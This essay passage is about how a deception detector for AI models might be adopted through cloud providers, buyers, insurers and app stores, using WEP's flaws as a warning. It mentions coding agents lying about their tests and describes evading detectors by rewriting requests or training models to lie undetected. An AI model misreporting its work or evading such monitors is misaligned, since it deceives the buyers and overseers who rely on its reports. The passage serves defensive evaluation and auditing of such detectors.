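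The safest course for the designer of an alignment method is to publish it and let each laboratory decide independently whether to use it. Competitors then don't have to agree on anything, which is another advantage of a method that works even if only one laboratory adopts it.

### Who could require it

If a laboratory ignores a method that is well packaged and requires few resources, four kinds of company or customer might act as gatekeepers and press the laboratory to adopt it. So far, their public requirements have had little to do with alignment.

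Cloud platforms are the closest equivalent to Chrome. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computers that laboratories need and sell access to other companies' models. Their published rules mostly restrict what customers may do. Microsoft, for instance, turns on content filters by default for the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, and customers need its approval to switch them off. This default is useful, but it puts no conditions on how OpenAI trains or tests the models. Private contracts may include such conditions.

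Large customers have asked mainly for documents. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain items such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy when they buy language models. Private companies often ask suppliers for security certificates, which cover matters such as who can read customers' data. Customers can also press laboratories to remove restrictions, as the Pentagon did when it demanded unrestricted use of Claude.

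Insurers could charge a careless laboratory more, but many have preferred to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some specialist insurers cover losses from faulty chatbots after assessing the system. They mostly deal with businesses that use AI, and a claim over a faulty chatbot is far easier to price than a catastrophe that has never happened.

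App stores control access to phones, but their rules for AI concern content and privacy. In 2024, Google Play began requiring apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. In late 2025, Apple began requiring apps to get permission before sharing personal data with an outside AI company. Neither rule would reveal whether a model deceives its users. Businesses also reach models through programming interfaces, which bypass the stores.

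Large customers look like the most promising of the four for the deception detector, because a bank is harmed directly when its coding agent lies about its tests. The bank could ask an independent tester to measure how often the agent makes false reports, and refuse to buy it if the rate exceeds a stated limit. The bank should set the limit and let the laboratory choose the detector.

### The risk of spreading a weak method

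The rules so far favour methods that are cheap, quick to install and unlikely to upset customers. Such a method may do very little. Worse, a laboratory that installs it may think it has dealt with the problem, and regulators and customers may agree.

WEP, a wifi encryption method, spread because it was so easy to deploy, but eavesdroppers could break it. It encrypted each packet by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, generated from the network's password and a 24-bit number that was supposed to change with every packet. A 24-bit number has only about 16.8 million possible values. If a device picks them at random, there is an even chance of a repeat after about 4,800 packets, which a busy network can send within seconds. When two packets use the same stream, an eavesdropper can combine them to cancel out the stream, and then work out the two messages from what is left.

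In 2001, four years after the standard appeared, the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found a worse flaw that let an attacker recover the password itself. By 2007, other researchers could recover it in under a minute.

People went on using WEP long after that. A replacement was on sale in 2003, but in 2005 intruders got into the American retailer TJX through a shop's wifi network that still used WEP, and eventually stole more than 45 million card numbers. A method that is easy to adopt can be hard to get rid of, because its users already believe they are protected. Thaler and Aboba note that WEP itself couldn't be extended, but the wider wifi standard left room for a successor. The detector should likewise have a fixed interface and a replaceable core, so that a laboratory can install a better version without redoing the engineering.

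Cheap detectors have known weaknesses. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini rewrite requests for cyberattacks as stories, the detector they selected missed 42% of the rewritten requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs over 10,000 times as much, missed 21%. On ordinary tests, the gap can vanish or reverse. In a preliminary comparison, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that activation detectors beat two larger language models at spotting harmful prompts. A buyer who saw only results like these wouldn't know how the detector performs when someone is trying to fool it.

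Outside cryptographers found WEP's flaws after millions of people already depended on it, but they could have found them earlier. Independent testers could examine the deception detector before laboratories depend on it. They could train a set of models, give half a hidden habit of lying about some topic, and ask the detector's makers to identify that half. The testers would know the right answers, which nobody does for a commercial model. They could also try to train a model to lie without setting off the detector, and publish how long it took.

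*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) applies a simple version of this idea to testing tools. It runs the same scenarios on an ordinary model and on a copy with its safety training removed, ten times each, and checks whether the tool's scores distinguish the two. At least one of Petri's 38 default scores passed the full series of checks. Some others failed, in some cases because they measure things unrelated to safety. Petri's developers found that its absolute scores shift with the choice of scenarios, while comparisons between models remain informative. A promise to keep a Petri score below a fixed number would therefore commit a laboratory to very little.

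Testers need access and independence to do this work. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded AVERI, an institute that presses for outside audits of frontier models (Fortune, 2026). Six companies have agreed to hire auditors under the White House Accord, and those auditors could run such tests if the companies let them choose what to examine.

Passing would still not prove that the detector catches deception that nobody planted in the model. A laboratory could reasonably use it anyway, since a detector that catches some lies with almost no overhead is better than none. But the laboratory should publish the miss rate alongside the overhead, have outsiders repeat the tests on each new model, and avoid using the detector as a reason to relax other safeguards.
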